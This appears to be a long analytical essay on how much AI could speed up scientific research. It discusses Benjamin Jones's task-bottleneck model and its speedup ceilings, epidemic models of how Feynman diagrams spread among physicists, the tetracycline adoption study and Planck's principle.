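The point about bold users is much stronger for research than for the economy, because one team is enough to take the next step. It is strongest for AI research, where the same company can make a discovery, test it and use it. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) replied in general terms that its view would hold even if AI could improve itself, because many limits lie outside the AI system and better technical design cannot remove them. By July 2026 Narayanan was more guarded. *What will be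 left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) defended the framework "unless and until" some break with the past occurs, and gave self-improving AI as an example. It still denied that any lab breakthrough would suddenly put everyone out of work.

### How the view has fared in 2026

The economic forecast has held up so far, though it covers decades and less than two years have passed. In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan cited the journalist Derek Thompson's observation that US growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable to AI. In November Vinsel told a meeting of historians that people were taking up generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable" (*GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, 2026).

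Software has moved faster than Narayanan and Kapoor expected. In 2025 they wrote that AI's effect on real-world software engineering appeared modest. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of AI agents had built an operating system for $916.92 from a single prompt. Narayanan, Kapoor and three colleagues pointed out that the prompt ran to thousands of lines and that Google had not released the code, but they accepted that evidence was mounting that agents could work on some tasks for very long periods without getting stuck. They still hold their wider view. In essays listed in *At a glance*, they argued in June 2026 that AI won't replace software engineers and in August that agents can't yet do open-ended AI research.

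Mathematics has departed furthest from their expectations. They thought AI would need experiments on people or organisations to extend knowledge, but the AI proofs of 2026 needed none. Their concern about understanding has held up better, since mathematicians at first learned very little from the Navier–Stokes proof.

Their reasoning helps explain why mathematics moved first. In 2025 they noted that AlphaZero, a game-playing program, had mastered its games within hours because it could play against itself and its mistakes did no harm. Proof-checking software gives AI similar conditions, because it can test each attempt quickly and a failed proof harms nobody. Drug trials and economic policy lack these conditions, so AI's speed in mathematics is weak evidence that medicine or social science will soon move as fast.

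## The case that the slowest remaining tasks set the limit

AI could transform one field of research and hardly change the pace of another, depending on which tasks it leaves to people and laboratories. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025) models this effect in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*. He takes up Amodei's question about the marginal returns to intelligence and concludes that even extreme intelligence brings a small return if it covers only a minority of the tasks.

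### Research as a list of tasks

Jones treats a research project as a long list of tasks, such as choosing a question, writing code, running an experiment and analysing the data. People can do all of these tasks, and machines, which for Jones include microscopes and particle accelerators as well as AI, can do some of them. The automation share, γ (gamma), is the fraction of tasks that machines can do, and *M* is how productive machines are at those tasks on average. A third quantity, θ (theta), measures how strongly the weakest tasks hold back the rest.

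Progress then follows from a production function, an equation that turns inputs into output:

rate of progress = *ζ* × *Z*^*φ* × [∫ *r*(*j*)^*θ* d*j*]^(1/*θ*), with *θ* < 0

Here *Z* is whatever the researchers want to improve, such as the survival of heart patients, and *r*(*j*) is how much they and their machines get done on task *j*. The expression in square brackets, with its outer exponent, is a kind of average over the tasks. The constant *ζ* sets the scale, and *φ* determines whether progress gets easier or harder as the field advances.

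The kind of average depends on θ. If two equally important tasks each start with an output of 1, and a machine raises the output of one of them without limit, then the ordinary average (θ = 1) and the geometric mean (θ = 0) also rise without limit. But the harmonic mean (θ = −1), which is the kind of average in Amdahl's law, never gets past 2.

### Why Jones sets θ at about −1

The figure comes from a 2019 study by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Jones. They estimated an equation like the one above for each of hundreds of scientific and technological fields by measuring how output varied with the people who did the work. They found θ below zero in every field and about −1 in the median one. This is direct evidence, but it comes from differences among people, not machines. Jones argues that the same principles apply to both.

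He also points to tasks that machines have already sped up enormously. Inverting the matrix for one large statistical analysis would take him a lifetime by hand, and his computer does it in a minute, but economics has not sped up nearly as much. Telescopes and microscopes improved on the human eye just as drastically. AlphaFold brought a similar improvement in predicting protein structures, but it has not sped up drug design as a whole very much. These cases suggest that θ is low, but they don't show that it is exactly −1.

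### How high the ceilings are

In the model, a laboratory has a fixed budget and divides it among tasks as well as it can. When machines make some tasks almost free, it can spend the savings on the others. Jones derives a ceiling for each of several cases, and all of them have the same form. Let *h* be the share of today's spending that goes to tasks AI will neither improve nor take over. If machines become infinitely good at everything else, progress speeds up by

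ceiling = (1/*h*)^(1 − 1/*θ*)

With θ = −1 the exponent is 2, so the ceiling is 1/*h* squared.

Roughly two thirds of research spending in the US and other rich countries pays for labour, so Jones assigns the other third to machines. If machines become infinitely good at the tasks they already do, *h* is 2/3 and progress speeds up 2.25 times. That estimate is generous, because much of the machine third pays for buildings, materials and instruments. If AI does only half of the machine tasks, *h* is 5/6 and the maximum speedup falls to 1.44 times.

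To get far beyond this, AI has to take over tasks that people do now. Suppose machines are infinitely good at all their present tasks and also take over a quarter of the human ones. The tasks left to people then account for half of today's spending, and the ceiling is 4. If machines take over 90% of human tasks, the rest account for a fifteenth of today's spending, and the ceiling is 225.

A tenfold speed-up requires AI to take over at least about half of human tasks, and if it takes over only half, machines must be almost infinitely productive. If AI takes over 60% of human tasks, machines need to become about 100 times as productive as they are today, and at 80%, about 10 times. Jones concludes that Amodei's "country of geniuses" would not bring a tenfold speed-up if people had to do more than half of their present research tasks away from a computer. Even if machines took over every task,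 progress would speed up only 2.25 times if they did half of the tasks at the start and never got any better.

Much of the disagreement with MacAskill and Moorhouse is about θ, which sets how easily thinking can substitute for physical inputs. When they allowed for physical work, they in effect set θ to zero, so enough thinking could make up for any shortage of equipment. At θ = −1, with physical inputs fixed at their 30% share, even unlimited thinking would raise total research input only 3.3-fold, compared with the 620-fold increase needed for their scenario of a century's progress in a decade.

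### If people must keep 30% of their tasks

Absorption and adoption also fit this model if they count as research tasks. Suppose people must still do 30% of the tasks they do now, because someone has to understand each result and decide whether to rely on it. Suppose also that machines do everything else instantly and at no cost. The human tasks account for 30% of two thirds, or 20%, of today's spending, so the ceiling is 5 squared, or 25.

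Amdahl's law gives a ceiling of only 5 for the same tasks. The other factor of five comes from spending the money that machines free up on the tasks that must stay human. Suppose a laboratory spends $1 million a year and takes 100 weeks to get each result, and the human tasks take $200,000 a year and 20 of the weeks. (In the model, when θ is −1 and the laboratory spends its budget well, a task's share of the money equals its share of the time.) Once machines do the rest, each result takes 20 weeks, which is five times faster, and the laboratory has $800,000 a year to spare. It can then hire five times as many people for the human tasks. If they finish in a fifth of the time, each result takes four weeks, which is 25 times faster than at the start.

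If the human tasks take calendar time that money cannot shorten, the laboratory gets the first factor of five but not the second. The last column of the table gives the ceilings for this case.

| What machines do infinitely well | Share of spending left | Ceiling if money can move | Ceiling if time is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of today's machine tasks | 5/6 | 1.44 | 1.2 |
| All of today's machine tasks | 2/3 | 2.25 | 1.5 |
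| Also 25% of human tasks | 1/2 | 4 | 2 |
| Also 70% of human tasks | 1/5 | 25 | 5 |
| Also 90% of human tasks | 1/15 | 225 | 15 |

When time is fixed, a tenfold speed-up requires machines to take over about 85% of human tasks instead of about half.

Absorption belongs partly in each column, because hiring more readers raises a field's capacity but does little to shorten the delay over a single hard proof. The supply of experts also limits hiring. Jones takes wages as given, which is reasonable for research as a whole because research is only about 3% of the economy. But a small specialty that suddenly needed five times as many experts would have to train them first, so for some years its ceiling would be closer to 5 than to 25.

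### What stays scarce when reasoning is cheap

DeBardeleben, a researcher at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the US, starts from the premise that AI does nearly all scientific computer work better, faster and more cheaply than people. He expects a "scarcity inversion", in which hypotheses, software and analysis become plentiful and other things limit the pace of science. Scientists would still have to choose questions worth pursuing, get access to the physical world, and establish which claims the evidence supports. Institutions would also have to make decisions and take responsibility for them.

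He imagines a search for a material that can survive an extreme environment. AI agents propose 10,000 compositions, and simulations narrow them to 40. The programme chooses six to make, but there is only enough instrument time to measure two. Proposing 100,000 compositions would not make time to measure a third. Better reasoning could still help by choosing two more promising samples, so the number of measurements limits progress less strictly than it first appears.

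DeBardeleben considers the objection that capable AI should make selection and validation easier too, since both involve reasoning. He agrees that AI can improve the analysis, but argues that a model cannot use a measurement nobody has made and that authority has to come from an institution. The point about authority is weaker, because an institution can choose to let machines make more decisions. His argument also favours laboratories like his own, which have rare instruments and protected data.

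Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind reach much the same view of physical testing in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026). They expect the cost of generating ideas to approach zero while testing stays expensive unless someone invests heavily in laboratories. They consider two alternatives to laboratory experiments but conclude that experiments remain necessary. AI could search existing data such as hospital records, but these mostly reveal correlations, which don't reliably predict what a new treatment will do. It could also run simulations, which help discard weak ideas but often only roughly resemble the real process.

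### Weak links in the whole economy

The same reasoning gives surprisingly small estimates of economic growth. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026) call tasks "weak links" when all are essential, so plenty of one cannot make up for a shortage of another. They assume even stronger bottlenecks than Benjamin Jones does, equivalent to a θ of about −2.3.

Software makes up about 2% of the US economy. On this assumption, if machines did all of its tasks infinitely well, output would rise by less than 1% (about 2% at θ = −1). If they also did all the thinking work a person can do at a computer infinitely well, which Jones and Tonetti put at a third of the economy, output would rise by only 18%. Both calculations hold the output of all other tasks fixed, as in the last column of the table, so they leave out any gain from moving people and money to the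 remaining tasks.

Jones and Tonetti also estimate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, while their existing machines improved just as fast, 87% of productivity growth up to 2023 would have disappeared. Better machines therefore helped mainly because firms used them for more tasks, which fits Benjamin Jones's emphasis on the automation share. The exact figure is less reliable because Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to estimate which tasks businesses had automated each year, a measurement they call "heroic". With the strongest bottlenecks they tested, the figure falls to 57%.

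In their model, if machines did 95% of tasks infinitely well but could never do the last 5%, output would rise by a factor of about 3.6. Growth would then slow to the rate at which people get better at the remaining 5%. Charles Jones (2026) gives an example of such tasks in science in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. Computers invert matrices quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

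Benjamin Jones notes that bottlenecks can limit science twice, first within each field and again when society combines progress from different fields. For example, if AI cured all cancers but left heart disease and dementia untouched, people would live longer, but not enormously longer. He thinks a speed-up of 1.2 or 1.5 times may be much more feasible than tenfold, and that even the smaller speed-up would make a huge difference over a century or more.

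### A middle position on human judgement

In *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) take a position between those of two economists, Daron Acemoglu and Charles Jones. Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise productivity by at most 0.55% over ten years. He left out large changes to science because he thought them unlikely in that time. Before the work on weak links, Jones explored what would follow if AI raised economic growth to perhaps 10% a year by producing new ideas. Agrawal and colleagues agree with Jones that AI is already changing how scientists find ideas, and with Acemoglu that bottlenecks and human judgement will remain important.

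They divide research into four stages. A team looking for a drug first needs a question, such as how to block a malfunctioning protein, then an idea about what kind of molecule might bind to the protein, then a specific molecule to try, and finally a test. AI helps most where there is a lot of data to search, so it is especially useful for designing molecules. People keep an advantage where data are sparse and someone has to judge what is interesting or plausible.

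Agrawal and colleagues give an example of AI and people working together. Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan used an algorithm to alter photographs of arrested people so that a judge would be more likely to release them before trial. The algorithm couldn't explain what it had changed, so the researchers asked people to compare the photographs. Those people said the faces differed in how well groomed and how full-faced they looked. Today's AI models can also describe photographs, so that step may no longer need a person. Agrawal and colleagues accept that AI may eventually match human judgement, but assume it won't do so across the full range of scientific tasks for about ten years.

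Their formula implies faster progress than their description of it does. They multiply the productivities of the four stages, so making design ten times as productive makes science ten times as productive even if testing stays the same. Like a geometric mean, this product has no ceiling unless its factors do. Some of them do because they are probabilities, such as the chance of finding a question in a given period, and a probability cannot exceed 1. For a field where testing takes years, Benjamin Jones's average is more realistic.

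### Can science get around its slow tasks?

The ceilings depend heavily on θ, which no law of nature fixes. At θ = −0.5, AI would need to take over only about 30% of human tasks to make a tenfold speed-up possible, compared with about 68% at θ = −2. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), a reply to Jones and Tonetti, argues that quantities economists estimate from past decades may change once AI arrives. θ could change if, for example, better planning let scientists learn as much from fewer experiments. There is reason to doubt this, though, because computers and microscopes improved enormously in the past and the slow tasks still mattered afterwards.

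The same essay points out that AI may make people more productive at the tasks they keep. Jones's model omits this effect because each task is done by either a machine or a person, and human productivity is fixed. The omission is important for absorption. If an AI tutor halved the time people need to understand a result, people would still have to do the understanding, but both ceilings in the earlier illustration would double, to 50 and 10.

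New methods can also shrink or remove a bottleneck. Tomašev and colleagues note that reading a human genome, once extremely expensive, now costs several orders of magnitude less. Companies and scientists have good reason to aim their inventions at whatever holds them back most. Jones and Tonetti's model leaves this out, because its new ideas improve machines on all tasks rather than mainly on the slow ones. The model does allow new ways of doing old tasks, as when farmers went from hand tools to oxen to tractors, but the number of tasks never falls.

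New tools can also create new tasks for people, such as reading what the machines produce. The economist Bronwyn Hall, in comments that Benjamin Jones discusses, observes that computers vastly sped up important tasks in particle physics, yet people still do a high share of the work.

Finally, Jones's ceilings describe only the speed-up immediately after AI improves. If ideas get harder to find, the speed-up fades. Suppose AI suddenly makes research ten times as productive and then stops improving, while research effort keeps growing by 4% a year. By MacAskill and Moorhouse's formula, technology would advance about five times as fast over the first decade as it would have otherwise, but only about three times as fast over the first 30 years. The speed-up would stay at ten times only if AI kept getting better or more plentiful.

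### Why mathematics and drug development differ

Mathematics needs no experiments, so each attempt can build immediately on the last, as DeBardeleben explains. If only 5% of today's spending went to tasks that machines could not improve, the maximum speedup would be 400-fold, or 20-fold if those tasks took a fixed amount of time.

Drug development has many more such tasks. Trials need volunteers, and Tomašev and colleagues report that difficulty finding and keeping them often delays trials or ends them early. More precise treatments could make this worse by dividing patients into smaller groups. Despite better computer-aided design, the inflation-adjusted cost of developing an approved drug has roughly doubled every nine years. More money can pay for more hospitals to recruit patients, but a trial still cannot show within one year whether a drug extends life by five years. If 60% of the spending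 stayed with tasks like these, the ceiling would be 2.8, or 1.7 with fixed time.

The shares of 5% and 60% are only illustrations. Jones suggests measuring the real shares with AI benchmarks such as PaperBench, which divides the replication of 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 tasks. In 2025 the best AI could replicate 21% of the work. Such a figure soon goes out of date, and it leaves out how much time and money each task takes.

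Mathematicians also have more control over their limit than drug developers do. If they insisted on understanding every proof before building on it, and that work made up 30% of today's spending, their ceiling would fall from 400 to about 11, or from 20 to 3.3 with fixed time. They could raise it again by letting machines build on proofs that nobody has read. Drug developers cannot skip a five-year trial unless they find another way to learn whether the drug works.

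## How fast do ideas spread from one scientist to another?

How long people take to absorb and adopt a result depends partly on how it reaches them. The best-documented case is Feynman diagrams, a method of calculation that physics students now routinely learn. Richard Feynman presented the diagrams to colleagues in 1948, and some leading physicists were still struggling with them years later.

### The confused reception of Feynman diagrams

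Kaiser's *Physics and Feynman's Diagrams* traces the diagrams from their inventor to their users. In the 1940s physicists were stuck on quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light and charged particles interact. Two electrons repel each other by exchanging photons, particles of light, and an accurate prediction requires adding up many possible exchanges. Rough approximations worked, but more exact calculations kept giving infinity, and the algebra was unwieldy. In the mid-1930s a student of Werner Heisenberg attempted just the first round of corrections and ended up with hundreds of terms.

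Feynman drew a diagram of each possible exchange, with straight lines for electrons and wavy lines for photons. Each line and junction stands for a mathematical factor. Two electrons can exchange two photons in nine ways, for example, so a physicist draws nine diagrams, turns each into a formula and adds the results. The diagrams made it much harder to omit a term by accident, and Feynman then removed the infinities one formula at a time.

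Richard Feynman introduced his diagrams in the spring of 1948 to 28 theorists at Pocono Manor, an inn in Pennsylvania. The talk went badly. Julian Schwinger of Harvard had already spent most of the day explaining a different solution to the same problem, so Feynman had to rush. Niels Bohr, Paul Dirac and Edward Teller kept interrupting to ask how the diagrams fitted the principles of quantum physics, and others asked in exasperation what the rules were.

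The confusion lasted long after the meeting. Hans Bethe, Feynman's senior colleague at Cornell and a world expert on the theory, repeatedly asked Feynman to coach him. Robert Marshak, who had been at Pocono, had to ask Feynman to do calculations for him. In the winter of 1950, a graduate student and two postdocs (researchers who have recently finished a doctorate) wrote to each other to find out why they kept getting different answers to the same problem. As late as 1953, Leonard Schiff of Stanford thought it worth mentioning in a letter of recommendation that his student understood the diagrams.

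### Dyson and the travelling postdocs

Freeman Dyson, a young English mathematician who had come to Cornell to study physics, did more than anyone to change this. He talked with Feynman through the spring of 1948 and on a long drive across the country, then spent part of the summer talking with Schwinger. By September he was the only person who had discussed both methods at length with their inventors. He soon proved that the two methods were mathematically equivalent, and wrote step-by-step rules for drawing the diagrams and translating them into formulas. His two papers came out months before Feynman's.

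Physicists therefore had written instructions almost from the start, but most learned the method from someone who already used it. In the autumn of 1948 Dyson moved to the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, where he joined 11 other young theorists on two-year stays. Their new building wasn't ready, so they shared a single office for much of that autumn, and Dyson taught them the method. Two of them, Robert Karplus and Norman Kroll, went on to calculate the strength of the electron's magnetism far more precisely than anyone had thought possible before the war. Eight years later other physicists found errors in their algebra, but these affected only the fifth decimal place.

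The postdocs then took jobs at other universities and trained their own students. Between 1949 and 1954, 114 authors used the diagrams in the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal. The Princeton postdocs, or students and colleagues they had taught, wrote more than four fifths of these articles. Nearly all the remaining authors had been in direct contact with Feynman.

Departments outside this network could read the same journals, but even years later they did not use the diagrams. Fritz Rohrlich, one of the first people Dyson taught, had to advise a graduate student at the University of Pennsylvania to change topic or drop out, because nobody there could teach the method.

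Karplus and Kroll were using the diagrams for new research in 1949, little more than a year after Pocono. For a chain of results, this is the time that matters in the delay formula, because the next step needs only one capable team. The wider profession took much longer to adopt the diagrams, which limited how many problems physicists could attack with them.

### An epidemic model of the diagrams

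In *The power of a good idea*, Bettencourt, Cintrón-Arias, Kaiser and colleagues estimated how quickly the use of Feynman diagrams spread from person to person. They went page by page through the main physics journal of each of three countries and counted the authors who used the diagrams. The counts cover 1949 to 1954 for the USA and Japan, and 1952 to 1959 for the USSR. A citation search would not have worked, because many authors cited Feynman or Dyson without using the diagrams, and others used them without citing either.

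The researchers then borrowed models from the study of epidemics, which sort a population into classes and describe how people move between them:

- Susceptible people could take up the idea but have not met it yet.
- Exposed people have met it and are learning it.
- Infected people use it and can pass it on.
- Sceptics have turned against it and may put others off.
- Recovered people no longer use it.

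No single model used all five classes. In one of the simpler ones, susceptible people meet a user, spend some time learning and then become users themselves. Two numbers govern the spread. The contact rate, β (beta), is how many people a year each user starts on the idea while nearly everyone is still susceptible. The apprenticeship time, 1/ε (epsilon), is how long they then take on average to become users. The best fits for this model were:

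| | USA | Japan | USSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact rate per year (β) | 1.0 | 6.0 | 3.7 |
| Apprenticeship time (1/ε) | 3.9 years | 5 months | 7 months |
| Susceptible people at the start | 479 | 30 | 3 |
| New susceptible people per year | 45 | 12 | 18 |

Japan had the highest contact rate in every model that Bettencourt and colleagues fitted. Physicists there had been working on methods similar to Dyson's, and several visited Princeton while he was developing his. A new national group of particle theorists circulated an informal newsletter and unpublished papers. From 1949 the university system grew tenfold, which moved young physicists around the country.

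The USA had many users but the lowest contact rate. American physics was growing very fast, so there were far more people to reach, and the model starts with about 60 Americans already learning. In the Soviet Union, the Cold War had cut off informal contact with American physicists just before the diagrams appeared. Lev Landau, the country's most influential theorist, kept the diagrams out of his seminar and told one interested student that it would be "immoral" to chase such fashions. Adoption sped up after physicists from the two countries began meeting again in 1955. The model represents the isolation mainly as a tiny number of people at the start, so the Soviet contact rate looks high.

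The apprenticeship times are less trustworthy than the contact rates. The researchers found the Japanese and Soviet figures unexpectedly short, because most of the users were graduate students who had trained for years. They preferred a fuller model with sceptics, in which learners also progress faster when they meet more users. In this model, the apprenticeship for learners who get no such help is about five years in the USA, one year in Japan and over four years in the USSR. But the model has 12 adjustable numbers to fit one rising curve per country, and at least four of the American values, including the apprenticeship time, lie at or very near the edge of the range the researchers allowed. The data are therefore weak evidence of how long an American physicist took to learn the method.

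In all the models, each user eventually passed the diagrams on to many others, mostly because physicists kept using them for decades. An infectious disease with such a low contact rate would die out, because patients recover within days or weeks.

### Faster contact or faster learning?

The simpler model also makes it possible to work out what happens if AI improves contact, learning or both. Let *I* be the number of users and *E* the number of people learning. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible and nobody has given up the idea, the two groups change as follows:

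d*E*/d*t* = β*I* − ε*E*

d*I*/d*t* = ε*E*

Users bring in new learners at the rate β*I*, and learners become users at the rate ε*E*. Once both groups are growing at the same steady rate *r*, the second equation becomes *rI* = ε*E* and the first becomes *rE* = β*I* − ε*E*. Replacing *E* with *rI*/ε and dividing by *I* gives

*r*² + ε*r* = βε

Suppose each user starts two people a year on the idea, and learning it takes a year on average. Then β = 2 and ε = 1, so *r* = 1, and the number of users grows a hundredfold in 4.6 years. The table compares this with the results of a tenfold improvement in β, ε or both.

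| | β | ε | Growth rate *r* | Time for users to grow a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4.6 years |
| Ten times faster learning | 2 | 10 | 1.7 | 2.7 years |
| Ten times more contact | 20 | 1 | 4 | 14 months |
| Both | 20 | 10 | 10 | 5.5 months |

If an AI tutor made learning ten times faster but changed nothing else, the idea would spread only 1.7 times as fast. Even instant learning would only double the growth rate, because new learners would still have to wait for a user to reach them. More contact helps more and has no such limit, but once contact is plentiful, each further tenfold increase makes the idea spread only about three times as fast, because every newcomer still needs a year to learn it. A tenfold improvement gives the full tenfold gain only if it applies to both learning and contact, so that every step happens ten times as fast.

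The result is similar with the American figures for Feynman diagrams. Ten times faster learning would have doubled the growth rate, and ten times more contact would have multiplied it by 3.7.

Today's software may improve contact less than it seems to, because β counts only the encounters that get someone to start learning in earnest. A program that recommends relevant papers might hardly change β, since any physicist in 1950 could find Dyson's articles. The two numbers also aren't fully independent. If students learned faster, their teachers would have time for more students, so a good tutor might raise β as well.

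If an AI tutor could teach a method as well as Dyson did, learners would not have to wait for contact with someone who already uses it. Everyone with the time and interest could start on the first day, and the only delay would be the apprenticeship. In the model, if apprenticeships average one year, half of these learners finish in about eight months. When the method spreads only through personal contact, at the starting rates in the table, going from one user to a thousand takes about seven years.

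The equation doesn't account for a shortage of people, which was a real limit in Japan. The model starts with 30 susceptible Japanese physicists and adds 12 a year, so at a higher contact rate, there would soon have been no one left to reach.

### Doctors and a new antibiotic

An epidemic model can fit the spread of an idea even if people did not get the idea from one another, because they may all have been reacting to the same outside influence. The most famous study of how professionals adopt something new probably mistook such an influence for person-to-person spread.

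In *Medical Innovation* (1966), James Coleman, Elihu Katz and Herbert Menzel described how a new antibiotic, tetracycline, spread among 125 doctors in four small Illinois cities after it went on sale in November 1953. Prescription records showed when each doctor first used it. In interviews, each doctor named up to three colleagues they discussed medicine with and up to three they asked for advice. The study became a standard reference for the view that new practices spread through social ties.

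Burt (1987), in *Social Contagion and Innovation*, later reanalysed the data and concluded that contagion was not the main reason the drug spread. Van den Bulte and Lilien (2001), in *Medical Innovation Revisited*, then examined the drug companies' marketing, which the earlier analyses had left out. Lederle, the first company to sell tetracycline, budgeted for 105 mailings to every doctor in the USA in the first year, about two a week, and its sales representatives visited doctors in person. Asked what had first influenced them, 57% of the doctors named sales representatives and 7% named colleagues. Colleagues mattered more towards the end of the decision, with 28% of doctors naming them as their final source of information.

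Van den Bulte and Lilien counted the pages of advertising in three medical magazines each month and assumed that the effect of old advertisements gradually faded. They estimated each doctor's chance of adopting the drug in a given month. When they ignored advertising, the odds of adopting the drug were two to three times as high for doctors whose contacts had all adopted it as for doctors with no contacts who had adopted it. Once they included advertising, this difference was no longer statistically significant on any of four measures of social influence, and Lederle's advertising had a strong effect.

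Their advertising figures changed from month to month but were the same for every doctor, so the analysis cannot fully separate the effect of advertising from that of anything else that grew over the same period, such as good reports in the medical press. The case against contagion is stronger than the case for marketing, because at any given time, doctors with more adopters among their contacts were not detectably quicker to adopt. The analysis may still have missed some influence between doctors, particularly if advertising made them aware of the drug and colleagues then persuaded them. A later study of doctors in Manhattan, *The Role of Targeted Communication and Contagion in Product Adoption*, found that both marketing and contagion mattered. But it put the social multiplier, the extra effect that marketing has because doctors influence each other, at only about 11%.

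Tetracycline also required almost no learning, whereas Feynman diagrams took months or years to learn. The drug closely resembled ones that doctors already prescribed, it had fewer side effects, and doctors could quickly see whether it worked. A company could tell every doctor about it at once, and they could start using it the next day.

The same objection could apply to the diagrams, since every physicist could read the same journals and many wanted better methods. The curves that Bettencourt and colleagues fitted cannot rule this out because, as Van den Bulte and Lilien point out, adoption can follow an epidemic-like curve simply when some people are readier to adopt than others. Kaiser's reconstruction of who taught whom is better evidence. Departments with the same journals but no trained colleague did not use the diagrams, and Bettencourt and colleagues know of only one case in the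 three countries where physicists learned them well enough from texts alone. This evidence is also imperfect, because departments that hired Princeton postdocs may already have been more interested in the problems that the diagrams solved.

The two cases suggest that an AI's result may spread as fast as someone can publicise it if people can use it without further training. A new way of thinking probably needs a teacher, whether human or AI.

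### Prestige and the uptake of AI

If ideas travel with people, they should spread further from universities whose graduates get jobs elsewhere. *Prestige drives epistemic inequality in the diffusion of scientific ideas* (Morgan, Economou and colleagues, 2018) examined this in computer science, using hiring records for about 5,000 faculty members at all 205 doctorate-granting departments in the USA and Canada, and the titles of some 200,000 of their publications. For five popular research topics, it found that departments sometimes took up a topic by hiring someone who already worked on it.

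They then simulated ideas spreading through this hiring network like an epidemic. In the simulation, ideas from prestigious departments spread faster and reached more of the network than equally good ideas from elsewhere, because a few prestigious departments train a large share of professors everywhere. This shows how large an advantage hiring alone could produce, but it doesn't measure how many good ideas the field has overlooked. Scientists also learn from papers, conferences and collaborators, which the simulation leaves out.

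Among the doctors, however, status, measured by how many colleagues had named a doctor as an adviser, made no difference to adoption once Van den Bulte and Lilien took into account how many journals the doctor received. Respected doctors seem to have adopted early because they read more. In any given month, doctors who thought keeping up with science was more important than spending more time with patients had about three times the odds of adopting the drug.

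Scientists' uptake of AI shows a similar pattern. Bianchini, Müller and Pelletier (2023), in *Drivers and Barriers of AI Adoption and Use in Scientific Research*, studied publications across all the sciences from 1980 to 2020. The scientists who brought AI into their fields tended to have a record of exploring new topics. They had more collaborators who were computer scientists, people with AI experience or early-career researchers. They also tended to work at institutions with highly cited research and a history of publishing on AI. Access to powerful computers mattered in only a few fields, such as chemistry and medicine.

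This is consistent with scientists learning AI methods from people who already know them, though scientists who want to use AI may also seek out such people as collaborators. The data end before chatbots became common. In 2020 a biologist usually needed a specialist's help to apply machine learning, but today the biologist can ask an AI system to write and run the code. Collaborators may therefore matter less now for starting to use AI, but they may still matter for judging whether its results are right.

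### Do established scientists hold ideas back?

The physicist Max Planck wrote in his autobiography that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up familiar with it. If he was right, faster discovery would do little to speed up science, because its pace would depend on how quickly one generation replaces another.

The spread of Feynman diagrams seems to support him. More than 80% of the authors who used them in the *Physical Review* were still graduate students or postdocs when they began, and most of the others were less than seven years past their doctorates. According to Kaiser, older physicists did not "re-tool". But few of them seem to have stood in the way. Oppenheimer, who ran the Princeton institute, was sceptical at first and held up Dyson's efforts there for several weeks, until Bethe intervened. Landau resisted for much longer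 in Moscow, but elsewhere young physicists mostly went ahead without their elders.

In *Planck's Principle* (1978), Hull, Tessner and Diamond tested Planck's claim by checking whether 67 British scientists had accepted the evolution of species by 1869, ten years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*. Age explained less than 10% of the variation in who accepted it. Among those who did, older scientists accepted it about as quickly as younger ones.

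The two cases may differ because accepting a claim is different from learning a skill. A 60-year-old naturalist could be persuaded by Darwin's book without having to work differently. A 60-year-old physicist who accepted that Feynman's method worked still had to spend months practising it, with fewer years left to benefit. Age may therefore slow the spread of new techniques much more than the spread of new conclusions, though two cases are not enough to establish this. If it does, a field that keeps needing new techniques depends heavily on its supply of students, which AI does not directly increase.

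Established scientists could also slow a field without opposing anything, if others hesitate to compete with them. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) compared the specialties of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active in research with similar specialties whose leading figures were still alive. The deaths had little to do with how promising the research was, so they provide a natural experiment, a historical event that changed conditions for some researchers and not others.

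After a leading scientist died, former collaborators published about 20% fewer papers in the specialty, while other scientists published about 8% more. These outsiders drew on different earlier work, and their papers were more likely than usual to become highly cited. Few of the leading scientists controlled grants or journals when they died, so direct obstruction can't explain much of the change. The economists who studied these deaths think outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a leader in the leader's own field.

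This is good evidence that Planck's effect exists, but an 8% increase is small next to the tenfold speed-up some people expect from AI. However, the study measures what happens when one leading scientist dies and the rest of the specialty, including its training, journals and habits, stays in place. A whole generation with the same assumptions could hold a field back more than any one of its members does.

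## What happened when many new ideas arrived at once?

Several times in the past century, political events suddenly gave scientists access to many results from outside their own community, or cut off that access. Economists treat these events as natural experiments and usually compare the people, topics or books affected with similar ones that were unaffected. But these comparisons alone don't show whether science sped up overall, because a 30% rise in work on one topic relative to another could mean that scientists are producing more or that some of them have just changed topic.

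### Soviet mathematics after 1990

For most of the Soviet Union's history, its mathematicians had little contact with the West. The authorities opened letters from abroad, and nobody could publish outside the country without special permission. Soviet and Western mathematicians came to specialise in different subjects. In the late 1980s, Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, but only 0.06 papers on statistics for every American one.

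After the Soviet Union collapsed, more than 1,000 of its mathematicians emigrated, 336 of them to the United States. *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (Borjas and Doran, 2012) shows that these 336 were unusually productive. They soon accounted for about 12% of American papers in the ten most Soviet-dominated fields.

Some Americans benefited immediately. Persi Diaconis of Harvard had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in the country who might know how to solve it. Then he asked a Soviet visitor, Nicolai Reshetikhin, whose colleagues at home had worked a lot on such problems. Diaconis expected that the two of them would solve it together.

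Borjas and Doran compared American mathematicians by how closely their earlier work matched Soviet specialities. The closest matches had the most to learn from the newcomers, but they also faced the most competition, and their output fell. They estimate that an American whose mix of fields matched the Soviet mix perfectly published about 2.2 fewer papers from 1992 to 2008 than one with an unrelated mix, a loss of about a third relative to the American average of 6.8. The decline began soon after 1990 and was no smaller in the 2000s. Americans who wrote papers with the émigrés avoided the fall in highly cited work seen among others in the same fields, but they produced no more of it than before.

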